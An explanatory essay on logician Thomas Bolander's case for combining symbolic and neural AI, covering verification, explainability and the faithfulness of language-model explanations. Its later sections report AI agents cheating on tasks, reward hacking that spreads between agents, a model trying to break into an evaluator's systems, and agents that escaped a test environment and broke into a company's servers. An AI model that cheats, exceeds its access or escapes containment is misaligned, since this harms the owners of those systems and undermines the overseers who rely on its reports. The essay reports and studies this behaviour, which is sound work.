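# Thomas Bolander's argument for combining symbolic logic with neural AI

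## Bolander and the two kinds of AI he compares

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has two long traditions. In one, people write down facts, rules or maps for a computer to reason over. In the other, a computer learns patterns from examples without anyone writing the rules. Thomas Bolander, a logician at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), argued in talks and articles between 2016 and 2019 that reliable AI needs both neural networks, which learn from data, and logical models, which a person can read and check. He made this case before ChatGPT existed, so the dates of his statements matter.

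Bolander took his PhD in logic at DTU in 2004 and has been professor of logic and AI there since 2019. DTU credits him with creating a branch of AI research called epistemic planning, in which a system takes other agents into account when it makes its own plans. He has sat on several Danish bodies concerned with AI and technology, including the SIRI Commission, the TechDK Commission and, according to his DTU profile, the government's expert group on tech giants. He also gave more than 100 public talks and debates in one five-year period. In some of them he plays a Baroque piece and a piece by a machine that has learned some of the rules of Baroque music, then asks the audience to vote on which is real, and many guess wrong. Most of the texts that set out his argument come from this public work, which he aimed at physics enthusiasts, management scholars and people in the humanities, and this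 is why his examples are so simple.

### Symbolic and subsymbolic AI

Bolander defines the two kinds of AI most clearly in *Matematiske modeller i kunstig intelligens* ("Mathematical models in artificial intelligence"), a June 2018 article for the Danish physics magazine KVANT. He treats all AI as the building of mathematical models of human thinking. Symbolic AI starts at the top, with conscious, verbal, logical thought, and uses mathematics such as logic, graph theory and combinatorics. Subsymbolic AI starts at the bottom, with a simplified model of brain cells and their connections, and uses mostly linear algebra and differential equations. In some texts he calls this second kind "connectionist". Researchers now call systems that join the two "neurosymbolic", but in these years Bolander calls them "combined".

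His first example of symbolic AI is the route finder in a satnav. The program stores the map as a graph, with junctions as points and stretches of road as lines between them. Finding the best way from Skælskør to Slagelse, two Danish towns, then means finding the best path between two points in the graph. Bolander concedes that one could dispute whether something so simple counts as AI, but the same algorithms steer characters in computer games and plan the movements of robots. It matters a great deal to him that a mathematician can prove whether a given algorithm always finds the shortest route.

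A symbolic chess program has similar advantages. It stores the possible positions and the rules of the game in readable form, so a programmer can see how it arrives at a move and can adapt it to another game fairly easily. But such systems usually have narrow abilities and do not learn from experience. For some tasks the approach is hardly usable. Programming a computer to tell dogs from cats this way would require an explicit description of the difference, and nobody has a good one. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, gives the clearer example of Instagram's filter for unacceptable nudity. No definition in words is precise enough to program, but a network can learn the category from a very large set of pictures that people have labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

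This kind of learning is the great strength of subsymbolic AI, which he thinks works best for perception. The weakness he sees is that nobody can fully predict or guarantee what a trained network will do. Even in 2018, he saw that one product could use both kinds of AI. He classed Siri and Amazon's Alexa as symbolic AI, except for their speech recognition, which was subsymbolic.

### How a network classifies a picture

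Suppose a network has to tell horses, zebras and mules apart. Its artificial neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer has one neuron for each pixel in the picture, the output layer has one for each animal, and at least one hidden layer lies in between. Each neuron receives signals from neurons in the previous layer, turns them into a single number and passes it on. Every connection has a weight, which sets how much its signal counts.

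Bolander's slides for a talk to Danish humanities researchers, *What is AI* (2019), show a neural network's outputs for one picture: 0.05 for horse, 0.8 for zebra and 0.3 for mule. The strongest signal determines the answer, which is "zebra". The outputs are signal strengths, not probabilities, since they add up to more than 1. No one programmed the network to look for stripes. If it classifies a zebra as a horse during training, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the output for similar pictures moves closer to the right answer.

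A network small enough to calculate by hand appears in a later talk. Bolander (2021), in *Hjerner, kunstig intelligens og matematik* ("Brains, artificial intelligence and mathematics"), takes pictures of just two pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, and asks for a network that recognises the pattern 1.0 followed by 0.0. Call the pixels i₁ and i₂. There are four weights, two of them +1 and two −1, and they give two outputs:

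- "right pattern": o₁ = i₁ − i₂
- "wrong pattern": o₂ = −i₁ + i₂

For the picture (1.0, 0.0), the first output is 1 and the second is −1, so the network gives the correct answer. Swapping the pixels swaps the signs of the outputs.

Anyone can see that this network checks which pixel has the higher value. They can also see where it goes wrong, since it counts an almost even grey, such as (0.51, 0.50), as the right pattern because 0.01 is more than −0.01. The networks that filter pictures on Instagram work on the same principle, but Bolander says they have millions or even hundreds of millions of weights, which together determine the answer. Weights are not unreadable in themselves, so neural networks are hard to read at least partly because of their size.

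### Explicit and implicit models

Most of Bolander's argument rests on a distinction between explicit and implicit models, which he illustrates with a cannon. Suppose someone wants to predict how far a cannonball will fly, given the angle of the barrel, the size of the charge and the wind. They could calculate the distance from an equation of motion based on the laws of mechanics, which is an explicit model. Or they could watch many shots under different conditions until they can predict the next one accurately, without ever writing down a law. They would then have an implicit model. Bolander compares this to how children learn to throw a ball. Children must have some model of how the ball moves, or they would never hit anything, but they do not solve equations in their heads. A neural network could also learn to predict the cannonball's range, but nobody could derive the equations of motion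 from its weights.

On level ground and without air, a cannonball's range is v² sin(2θ) / g, where v is the speed at which the ball leaves the barrel, θ is the barrel's angle and g is the strength of gravity. A reader can work out from this formula that 45 degrees gives the longest shot and that doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The formula also works for a cannon on the Moon if one changes g, whereas a network trained on shots fired on Earth has no such number to change and would need new shots to learn from.

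Bolander thinks people use both sorts of model. We throw snowballs by learned feel, but we plan a dinner party or a game of chess at least partly in words, step by step. He takes this as a reason to expect that machines will need both too. The argument is suggestive at best, since a machine need not solve a problem the way a person does, as he stresses elsewhere in the paper.

Bolander has drawn the line between the two kinds of AI in different ways. In 2018 he drew it by the level of human thought that a system imitates, in his November 2019 slides by whether the model is explicit or implicit, and in 2021 by whether people build the model or the computer builds its own. The satnav and the zebra network fall on the same sides of the line in all three versions, but a program that watches people play whist and works out the rules as logical formulas does not. In 2018 he counted such programs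 as symbolic, but under the 2021 version they would not be, because the computer builds the model itself. His argument requires the November 2019 version, because whether a person can check a model depends on its form, not on who or what built it.

### A model a robot can plan with

Bolander's fullest example of an explicit model is a robot looking at three boxes, with C on top of B and B on top of A. The robot describes the scene with a formula, in which ∧ means "and":

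    On(C, B) ∧ On(B, A)

If the robot is to move the boxes, it also needs a description of what moving them does. An action schema provides one. It is a template that gives the conditions for an action and the changes that follow from it. This one covers putting a thing x on top of a thing y, with ¬ for "not" and ∃ for "there is":

    Action:        Put(x, y)
    Precondition:  On(x, z) ∧ ¬∃u On(u, x) ∧ ¬∃w On(w, y)
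    Effect:        ¬On(x, z) ∧ On(x, y)

The precondition is that x is standing on something, called z, and that nothing is standing on x or y. Afterwards, x is on y instead of z.

Take Put(C, floor). Here x is C, y is the floor and z is B. The formula for the scene contains On(C, B), so the first part holds. It lists nothing on top of C and nothing on the floor, so the other two hold as well. The effect removes On(C, B) and adds On(C, floor), which leaves:

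    On(C, floor) ∧ On(B, A)

Moving B first would fail, because C is standing on it. The robot can work all this out before it touches a box, and it can search for a plan by linking such predictions together. If each possible arrangement of the boxes is a point and each action is a line from one point to another, finding a plan is the same problem as the satnav's. Bolander asks the robot to put the boxes in alphabetical order with A on top. The slides of an earlier talk (Bolander 2016, *Synergies Between Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Artificial Intelligence*) show a solution for the same three boxes: move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

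A model in this form also makes it possible to prove, for instance, that no box will ever have two others directly on top of it. This is true at the start, and the only way to add a box on top of y is Put(x, y), which requires that nothing is on y yet. It is just as easy to prove that the alphabetical stack takes at least three moves, because each of the three boxes has to end up on something other than what it stands on now, and each action moves one box.

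Checking the printed formulas this way reveals an error. The last step of the plan puts A onto B, which requires A to be standing on something, but the formula for the scene omits what A stands on. Adding On(A, floor) fixes this but breaks the first step, because under the schema the robot can't put C on the floor if something is already there. The full fix is to add the missing fact and apply the third part of the precondition only to boxes, since a floor has room for more than one. The 2016 slides already allow for this, since they show B being put on the table beside C.

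The error is harmless in a magazine article, and in one respect it supports Bolander, because a reader can trace it to a missing fact and one clause and fix both without retraining anything. But it also shows the limits of proof. One can prove from the printed formulas that the robot will never move box A. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false of real boxes because the model left something out.

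### His statements from 2014 to 2026

Bolander was interested in logic before he made his argument about trust. In April 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. The interview, *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, is about machines that reason about their own knowledge and that of others. Bolander wanted such machines to help people and keep out of their way, but he acknowledged that the full logics for this kind of reasoning were still too demanding to compute in practice. He describes AI as building mathematical models of human reasoning. He does not compare logic with neural networks or propose combining them.

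Bolander made the proposal in his November 2016 talk. He answered the question "symbolic or sub-symbolic" with "both!" and listed robustness, trust, explanations, generalisability and predictability as arguments for symbolic methods. The KVANT article followed in 2018. In September 2019 he gave a talk to management scholars titled *What do we lose when machines take the decisions?* The paper of the same name, Bolander (2019), which has "loose" for "lose" in its title, is the most complete statement of his case. In it he describes a trade-off between flexibility and guarantees, and ends by calling for a "deep integration" of the two approaches.

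The 2019 paper also contains his early view of language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Bolander asked GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, to continue the opening of one of his own sections. The result matched his style at first and then turned to *Star Wars*. He thought that training such a model on pictures or video as well as text would most likely be infeasible, at least with the techniques of the time. That expectation has not held up, as the leading models now routinely handle images.

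By April 2023 he was using GPT-4 in his daily work. He told Uniavisen, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, that he saw it as a kind of next level after looking something up in a book or on Google, with the bonus that one can ask follow-up questions (*The future is now*, 2023). In an interview published by DTU in March 2024, he calls ChatGPT "too good to ignore" and says that the development of AI is probably only beginning. He also says that people do not really know the technology's limits, and compares it to a car without mirrors, where one can either ban changing lanes or invent mirrors. He thinks AI will probably need both kinds of remedy. He does not mention explicit models as the mirrors in the 2024 interview, though he might have in 2019.

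Bolander's article *Humanoide robotter*, published on the Danish science site Videnskab.dk on 25 May 2026, opens with a humanoid robot that had run a half-marathon in China. He writes that it is hard to say whether a household robot is close, partly because it is very difficult to make a robot that gets around in our world both flexibly and robustly. His 2016 slides had used the same two words to divide the field, calling symbolic AI "robust" and subsymbolic AI "flexible", but the opening of the 2026 article does not make this division.

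Bolander neither restates nor withdraws his 2016 to 2019 argument in either interview. He still works with logic in his own research. In September 2023 he lectured in Beijing on getting from dynamic epistemic logic to socially intelligent robots (Peking University, *9月12日 Thomas Bolander报告*, 2023). Dynamic epistemic logic describes what several agents know and how events change that knowledge. He also leads a project on attention in epistemic planning that runs from 2025 to 2029 (DTU Compute, *Research projects*).

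## Why he says learned models cannot be guaranteed

Bolander claims that a system built by statistical learning can never be fully predictable or free of errors. More examples make a network's classifications better, but in his view never perfect. He concludes that the more intelligent, flexible and easily trained a system is, the less people can control it or guarantee what it will do, a trade-off he calls "fundamental and unavoidable". *Explaining Your Failures* (Bolander 2018), the slides for a January talk, already includes a diagram of this trade-off. He thinks people will still want proof for some software, such as databases and e-voting systems.

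The word "never" is too strong, because the two-pixel network in the previous section makes no mistakes about which pixel is brighter, and a training procedure could arrive at its four weights. "Predictable" also needs some care, because an image classifier with fixed weights gives the same output for the same picture every time, and anyone can find that output by running the network. His examples support the narrower claim that people usually can't know in advance whether the output will be right for pictures they haven't tried.

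### Where learned models go wrong

The 2019 paper starts with situations missing from the training data. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into the side of a semi-trailer at high speed without slowing down, and the crash was fatal. According to Bolander, the autopilot had detected a huge rectangle and classified it as a highway sign that the car could drive under. Tesla had designed the autopilot for highways only, so it had probably not trained the system on trailers turning out in front of the car. When Bolander gave another network a photo of a road sign on a gantry, it made the opposite mistake, and its top answer was "semi-trailer". In March 2019 a second Tesla on autopilot had the same type of fatal crash, and Bolander points out that a car doesn't automatically learn from its mistakes just because it contains a neural network.

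His explanation of the 2016 crash relies on a press article from July of that year, before the official investigation had finished. His November 2019 slides add a better documented case, in which a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her at 43.5 miles per hour, a distance of about 109 metres at that speed. It then kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". But the Wired journalists he quotes blamed software that made no allowance for jaywalkers, an omission programmers can make as easily in hand-written rules as in training data.

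A network can also lack a whole kind of information. In 2017 the cinema chain Nordisk Film and the IT University of Copenhagen trained a network to predict a film's success on a scale from 1 to 9. It received the genre, budget, cast, reviews, Twitter posts and much else, but its predictions were far worse than those of the chain's own experts. Bolander finds this unsurprising, since people can watch the film and the network could not. He gives no figures for either, so the size of the gap is unclear.

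He makes the same criticism of GPT-2, which learned from text alone. He compares this to learning Japanese from transcripts of conversations without anyone explaining what the words mean. He doubted that developers could add pictures or video, because of the data, model size and computing power needed. GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion parameters (mostly connection weights) and had cost an estimated $50,000 to train. But in March 2023 OpenAI presented GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, and in December Google followed with Gemini, trained on text, images, audio and video together. Bolander may still have been right about what GPT-2 lacked. He was wrong about what developers could build, but that doesn't affect his claim about guarantees, because a model trained on pictures can also fail on a picture unlike any it has seen.

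Errors and bias in the data also cause problems. When the Danish company LEO Innovation Lab wanted to train a network to recognise psoriasis, its experts disagreed with each other about the pictures, and sometimes with themselves when they saw the same picture twice. Bolander also cites a 2016 ProPublica report that a system for predicting reoffending overrated the risk for black people and underrated it for white people. He thinks biased historical data is the most likely reason. A rule-based system built from the same experts' judgments or the same records would have the same faults as a neural network.

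Bolander's best example of lost context is a picture of an Easter simnel cake, decorated with marzipan balls, which Instagram's filter blocked in 2015 as unacceptable nudity. By 2019, according to his slides, Facebook and Instagram were filtering 300 million pictures a day. At that volume, even a filter that was 99.99% accurate would misjudge 30,000 pictures daily. Developers can't simply make the network give more weight to context, because learning a general pattern often means ignoring it. To recognise a cat against any background, for example, a network has to disregard the background. There is also no simple way to tell the network that simnel cakes are not naked people. Instagram can only train it on more labelled pictures and, as Bolander puts it, "hope for the best". By contrast, a reader could fix the faulty formulas for the three boxes directly.

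Finally, networks learn correlations, whether or not one thing causes the other. Lenddo, which scores borrowers by how they use their phones, found that a low average battery level went with a low chance of repayment. Bolander doubts that it is fair to refuse someone a loan for not keeping their phone charged. The correlation is also unreliable. It may predict repayment well as long as nobody knows about it, but once borrowers find out, they can keep their phones charged without becoming any better at repaying loans, and the prediction fails.

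### What a proof covers

A proof that the satnav's algorithm always finds the shortest route applies only to routes on its map. If the map shows a bridge that has since closed, the satnav may send the driver there even though the proof is still valid.

To prove that the zebra network always recognises zebras, one would first have to define in terms of pixels which pictures show a zebra. Nobody has such a definition for zebras, or for dogs and cats. Symbolic systems have the same problem when they depend on a camera. The robot's formula On(C, B) is only useful if the system has identified the boxes correctly, and nobody can prove that it always will. So whether a proof is possible depends a lot on whether the task has an exact definition, not just on whether the system learned it. Bolander comes close to saying this when he writes that sensible behaviour is harder to guarantee in a less well-defined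 environment.

Where there is an exact definition, researchers can prove things about neural networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form of the problem. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a desired property ψ, one has to show that

    for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. They take one picture that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs from the original by no more than a set amount per pixel.

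The two-pixel network is small enough to do this by hand. Start with the picture (1.0, 0.0) and let each pixel change by up to 0.4, while staying between 0 and 1. Then i₁ is at least 0.6 and i₂ is at most 0.4, which gives:

- "right pattern": o₁ = i₁ − i₂ is at least 0.2
- "wrong pattern": o₂ = −i₁ + i₂ is at most −0.2

The network therefore gives the right answer for all of these pictures. There are infinitely many, so nobody could have shown this by testing them one at a time.

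This method becomes less precise in deeper networks, because it treats the outputs of each layer as if they were independent. Here o₁ + o₂ is always 0, but if another layer added the two outputs, the method would only show that the sum lies between −0.8 and 0.8. Better methods track how the outputs depend on each other and split the problem into cases when the bounds are still too loose, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLU neurons, a common type that replaces negative values with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

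Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call such verification an open problem. One of the standard tests uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the tools had 116 seconds per problem. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-2.

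Proofs exist for networks near the upper end of this range. *Veriphi* (2026) reports proofs for a network of 105.8 million parameters that plans cargo for Airbus's Beluga transport planes. For 4 of 10 sampled problems, the network's plans were proven to still meet the constraints if details such as delays or demand changed by up to 5%. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The competition's main test for them uses two image classifiers that its designers deliberately kept small, at about 70,000 parameters each, and that get only about 60% of ordinary test pictures right. In another test, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the proof covers only the small network that then classifies these lists.

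Even a successful proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers, and Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the result in borderline cases. A proof of local robustness also does not cover a zebra photographed from a new angle. Bolander's claim is therefore wrong for some precise properties of some networks, but it still holds for the tasks he cares about most, such as recognising whatever might appear on a road.

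### Capability and control in 2026

The trade-off is a separate claim, and newer measurements make it possible to test part of it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, covers how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs. In one case, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had the job of freeing up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, and these are some of the results:

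| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, yet it cheated least, so control does not always fall as capability rises. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than the older Opus 5. The figures are rough, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, but this can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

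The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model tried to cheat in AISI's hacking tests at least some of the time, but the rate showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI thinks the details of how developers train a model matter a great deal. As a claim about how often systems misbehave, the trade-off therefore looks wrong, or at least avoidable.

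Bolander's claim holds up better if it is about proof, because nobody has proved that any of these models will never cheat. By that standard GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are equally bad, but one of them cheats almost 80 times as often as the other, and anyone choosing an agent would want to know that. More capable models can even help with proof. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a verification tool in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition.

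Even if each run had only an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be about 55%. The runs may also not be independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on single agents may therefore be far too low for a team.

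Bolander had made a similar point about test data before such agents existed. In *Human vs machine intelligence* (2018), he says it is not enough for a system to be almost always right. He quotes a textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a pedestrian detector may do well on a large data set that happens to contain nobody getting on a bicycle. Failure rates also don't measure how bad a failure is. AISI once set a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. It did no damage, but AISI notes that the harm from cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

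### Testing instead of proof

Bolander's DTU colleague Søren Hauberg has much the same worry and recommends thorough testing. He explains his view in *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* ("AI is developing faster than we can understand it", 2026), an article that the Danish magazine Computerworld labels as an advertisement. Hauberg calls the training of AI models rather hope-based, because developers don't really know whether a model has learned the patterns they wanted. His example of a better approach is the self-driving car, which companies first introduced in limited areas under set conditions and then gradually allowed to do more.

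Bolander's 2019 paper contains a good example of the case for testing, so that case doesn't depend on a sponsored article. The Danish company Corti made a system that listens to emergency calls and warns the person answering if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. It gives quite a few false alarms and misses some real cases. But a study found that people and the system together detected more cardiac arrests, though they also sent out a few more ambulances. Bolander accepts this as an improvement, although nobody has proved anything about the network. It helps that the system has one known thing to detect and that a person still makes the decision. He warns that this protection disappears if people start to trust the system blindly, as he thinks the two Tesla drivers did.

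Testing requires many runs when failures have to be very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result only applies to conditions like those in the test. A company can keep a car within one district while it gathers this evidence. Agents with access to computers are harder to confine, and Hauberg also wants technical limits on what they can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment through a security flaw and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

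## Why he says trust requires explanation

Bolander thinks learned systems will always make some mistakes, so he needs a reason to trust them other than perfection. Bolander (2018), in *Trust and explainability*, the slides for a talk that May, lists three possible grounds for trusting a person, a company or an AI system:

- It is always right.
- It is almost always right. It may repeat a mistake, but only very rarely.
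- It is usually right, and when it is wrong, it has an acceptable reason that someone can explain. It does not make the same mistake twice.

Bolander thinks it is not enough for a system to be almost always right. He bases this on Russell and Norvig's pedestrian detector, whose test data left out people getting on bicycles. He concludes that a system that is not fully robust needs to be more transparent and explainable.

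Bolander's pedestrian example doesn't show that trust requires explanation. It shows that a detector can make few errors in a test and many on the road. If the detector made very few errors on the road, the example would give no reason to distrust it. An explanation could help engineers discover the problem, but so could a test with more cyclists.

He gives a better reason in his 2019 paper. Someone denied parole by a system may fairly ask why, and may want to discuss the answer, even if the system is almost always right. People can't tell from a low error rate whether their own case is one of the errors. European data protection law supports a similar demand. According to Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), it requires organisations that make automated decisions with legal or similar effects to give meaningful information about the logic involved and let people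 contest the result.

Explaining a mistake also doesn't prevent it from happening again. Instagram might find out exactly why its filter blocked a simnel cake and still have to retrain the network. A chatbot can follow a correction for the rest of a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake with the next person unless the developers store the correction or train on it.

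Bolander ended the talk by asking when it is realistic to expect explanations. He gave three questions one might ask a system: why it moved a marble into the red square, why it believed something was a horse, and why it believed something was red. Most people could explain moving the marble by saying what they were trying to achieve. To explain why they believed something was a horse, they might mention its mane, but they would have very little to say about why they believed something was red.

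### Explainability of and explainability by

The 2019 paper distinguishes two ways a decision can be explainable. "Explainability of" means that outsiders can explain what led to the decision. "Explainability by" means that whoever made the decision can explain it, and ideally discuss it further. Bolander imagines a hedgehog crossing a busy street. Researchers might explain its decision from what they know about animal behaviour, but the hedgehog can't. We would expect a person who took the same risk to be able to tell us why.

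Bolander's example of explainability for neural networks is LIME, a 2016 tool that highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most for its classification. LIME divides the picture into patches, hides different combinations of them and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a simple formula that weights each patch by how much it raised or lowered the output. Bolander would expect LIME to highlight the marzipan balls on the simnel cake.

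The two-pixel network from earlier shows why such highlights need care. Its output for "right pattern" is i₁ − i₂, which is 1 for the picture (1.0, 0.0). To hide a pixel, one has to replace it with something, and the result depends on what:

| Replacement | Output with i₁ hidden | Output with i₂ hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black (0.0) | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With black as the baseline, only the first pixel seems to matter, because the second was already black. Both pixels matter equally when the baseline is grey, which is closer to the truth because the network compares the two. So a tool can report its measurements correctly and still give a misleading explanation.

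Bolander thinks we probably need explainability if we want to trust AI as much as we trust other people. In 2019 he expected explainability to be exceptionally hard to achieve without a system that integrates language, planning and logical reasoning with learning and perception. He thought the system would most likely also need theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, know and intend. A doctor explaining a diagnosis, for example, has to consider what the patient already knows.

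### Two rules for using AI

From this Bolander derives two rules, which he calls demanding but reasonable. When AI takes over all or part of a task, the quality of the work should be at least as good as before on every measure. AI should also increase transparency, fairness and explainability.

He accepts Corti's cardiac arrest alarm, although it fails a literal reading of both rules. The alarm leads to a few more unnecessary ambulance trips, which is worse on one measure, and it makes nothing more transparent. Bolander defends it by arguing that recognising cardiac arrest from someone's voice and breathing is a perception task. Nobody expects the person answering the call to explain exactly which sounds made them suspicious, so adding the network removes no explanation that people had before. In practice, he weighs the extra cases found against the extra ambulance trips, and asks only for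 as much explanation as a person could have given.

He is more doubtful about a plan in the Danish government's national AI strategy of March 2019. The plan was to use patterns in past cases to help caseworkers choose what help to offer each unemployed person. Bolander objects that the data would lack things caseworkers normally learn by talking to people. The developers might also have to leave out much of each person's situation to find general patterns. The system would find correlations without reasoning about how a particular kind of help leads to a job. If people who took a certain course found work sooner, the course may have helped, or caseworkers may have offered it mainly to people who would have found work anyway. Finally, the system would give a decision with no explanation and no chance to discuss it.

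The last objection overlooks that the strategy described the system as an aid to caseworkers, just as Corti's alarm helps the people answering calls. A caseworker who had their own reasons for a choice could still explain it. But an explanation is more useful to an unemployed person, who has time to discuss the decision and may know facts that show it to be wrong, than to someone in cardiac arrest, who needs an ambulance.

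The rules look too strict when an opaque system would save lives. Suppose that human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance and an autopilot would kill 60, but nobody could explain the autopilot's crashes. The transparency rule would keep the autopilot off the road, and 40 more people would die. Bolander comes close to accepting this. He writes that an autopilot with fewer crashes isn't necessarily better than a human driver if its crashes are incomprehensible. In his defense, unexplained crashes are hard to prevent, and a good record on some roads may not carry over to others. But these worries shrink as the car drives more miles on more kinds of road. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works, because trials show that it is effective.

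Explanations can also do harm. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, cite research in which people working with AI decided faster but less accurately when it gave explanations. They also cite a warning that even useless explanations can make people rely on AI too much. Bolander fears this kind of blind faith in Corti's alarm, but in these cases an explanation would increase it.

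### How readable symbolic systems are

In the 2018 talk, Bolander calls neural networks "naturally opaque" and symbolic AI "naturally transparent", though difficult to build. One of his own examples of symbolic AI casts doubt on its transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could consider 200 million moves per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Although a programmer can read every rule it uses, nobody can read the whole search behind a particular move.

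Large sets of rules have a similar problem. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions, and a tree 20 questions deep can have just over a million endpoints. A person can easily follow the 20 answers that led to one decision, which may be all that someone refused a loan wants to know. But nobody could read the whole tree to check that it treats everyone fairly. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in 2016, two years before Bolander's talk, that a very long list of rules or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

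Stan and colleagues find the same difficulty when researchers extract rules from trained networks. For complex image data, the rules either become too numerous to read or cover only some of the cases. Extracted rules also only approximate the network, so even readable rules can be wrong about what it does.

Two reviews cover attempts to make AI more interpretable by combining neural networks with symbols. In one, Michel-Delétie and Sarker found 54 papers from major conferences in 2021 and 2022 that used neurosymbolic methods mainly to make AI more trustworthy. All but two were about interpretability. Many claimed the best results yet on their task, so an interpretable system need not perform worse. But the reviewers name only five papers with user studies, and note that researchers rarely check whether an explanation matches how the system decided.

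Stan and colleagues cover 273 studies from 2017 to June 2025. In 79 of them researchers extracted rules or other symbols from trained networks, in 71 they added symbolic knowledge during training, and in 123 they built hybrid systems. Researchers can get readable rules out of such systems, but studies with human subjects are scarce here too, so there is little evidence on whether people understand the systems any better as a result.

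### When language models explain themselves

Language models can now explain their answers in conversation without developers first giving them an explicit logical model. This meets part of Bolander's standard for explainability, and it happened much sooner than he expected. It is harder to establish whether the explanations are true. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer and "plausible" if it merely sounds reasonable.

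One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a word to the input and check whether the model's judgement changes. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains that staying late seems generous. The researcher then changes the sentence to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation should give the new word as a reason only if it changes the judgement, and should not leave it out if it does. The test can't detect influences that nobody thought to vary.

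*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reverses the task. The model has to edit a text so that its own classification of the text changes, and the researchers check whether it does. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the correlation between size and success was 0.87. But a model could do well here without knowing anything about its own workings. To make a positive film review negative, it could replace "wonderful" with "dreadful", which would change the answer of almost any competent classifier.

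A more useful measure is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The explanations therefore contain real information, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models did better within one family of open models, but there was no clear trend among proprietary ones.

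Other results are less encouraging. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested models' reports on their own states, such as "I'm uncertain". The experiment changed the wording of a situation but kept the model's functional state the same, and the reports still shifted. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the processes that produce their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. It also criticises the tests, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If Jordan's "secretly" changes an answer once, this may be chance, although repeating the test many times would help. Different tests can also reach different conclusions about the same kind of explanation, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November,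 still calls faithfulness an open problem.

People are not fully reliable about their own reasons either. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason. Bolander concedes that people can't describe all the reasoning behind a decision, but he thinks they can usually name the decisive factors, which the shoppers could not. It would therefore be unfair to require of AI a perfect self-knowledge that people lack. But we know a lot about how people tend to behave, from long experience and from being people ourselves, and we can't assume that a language model that gives a similar explanation will behave similarly.

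### Reading a network's internal activity

Researchers can also look for reasons inside the network without relying on the model's own explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One turns the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into text. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more of the original information the text must have preserved.

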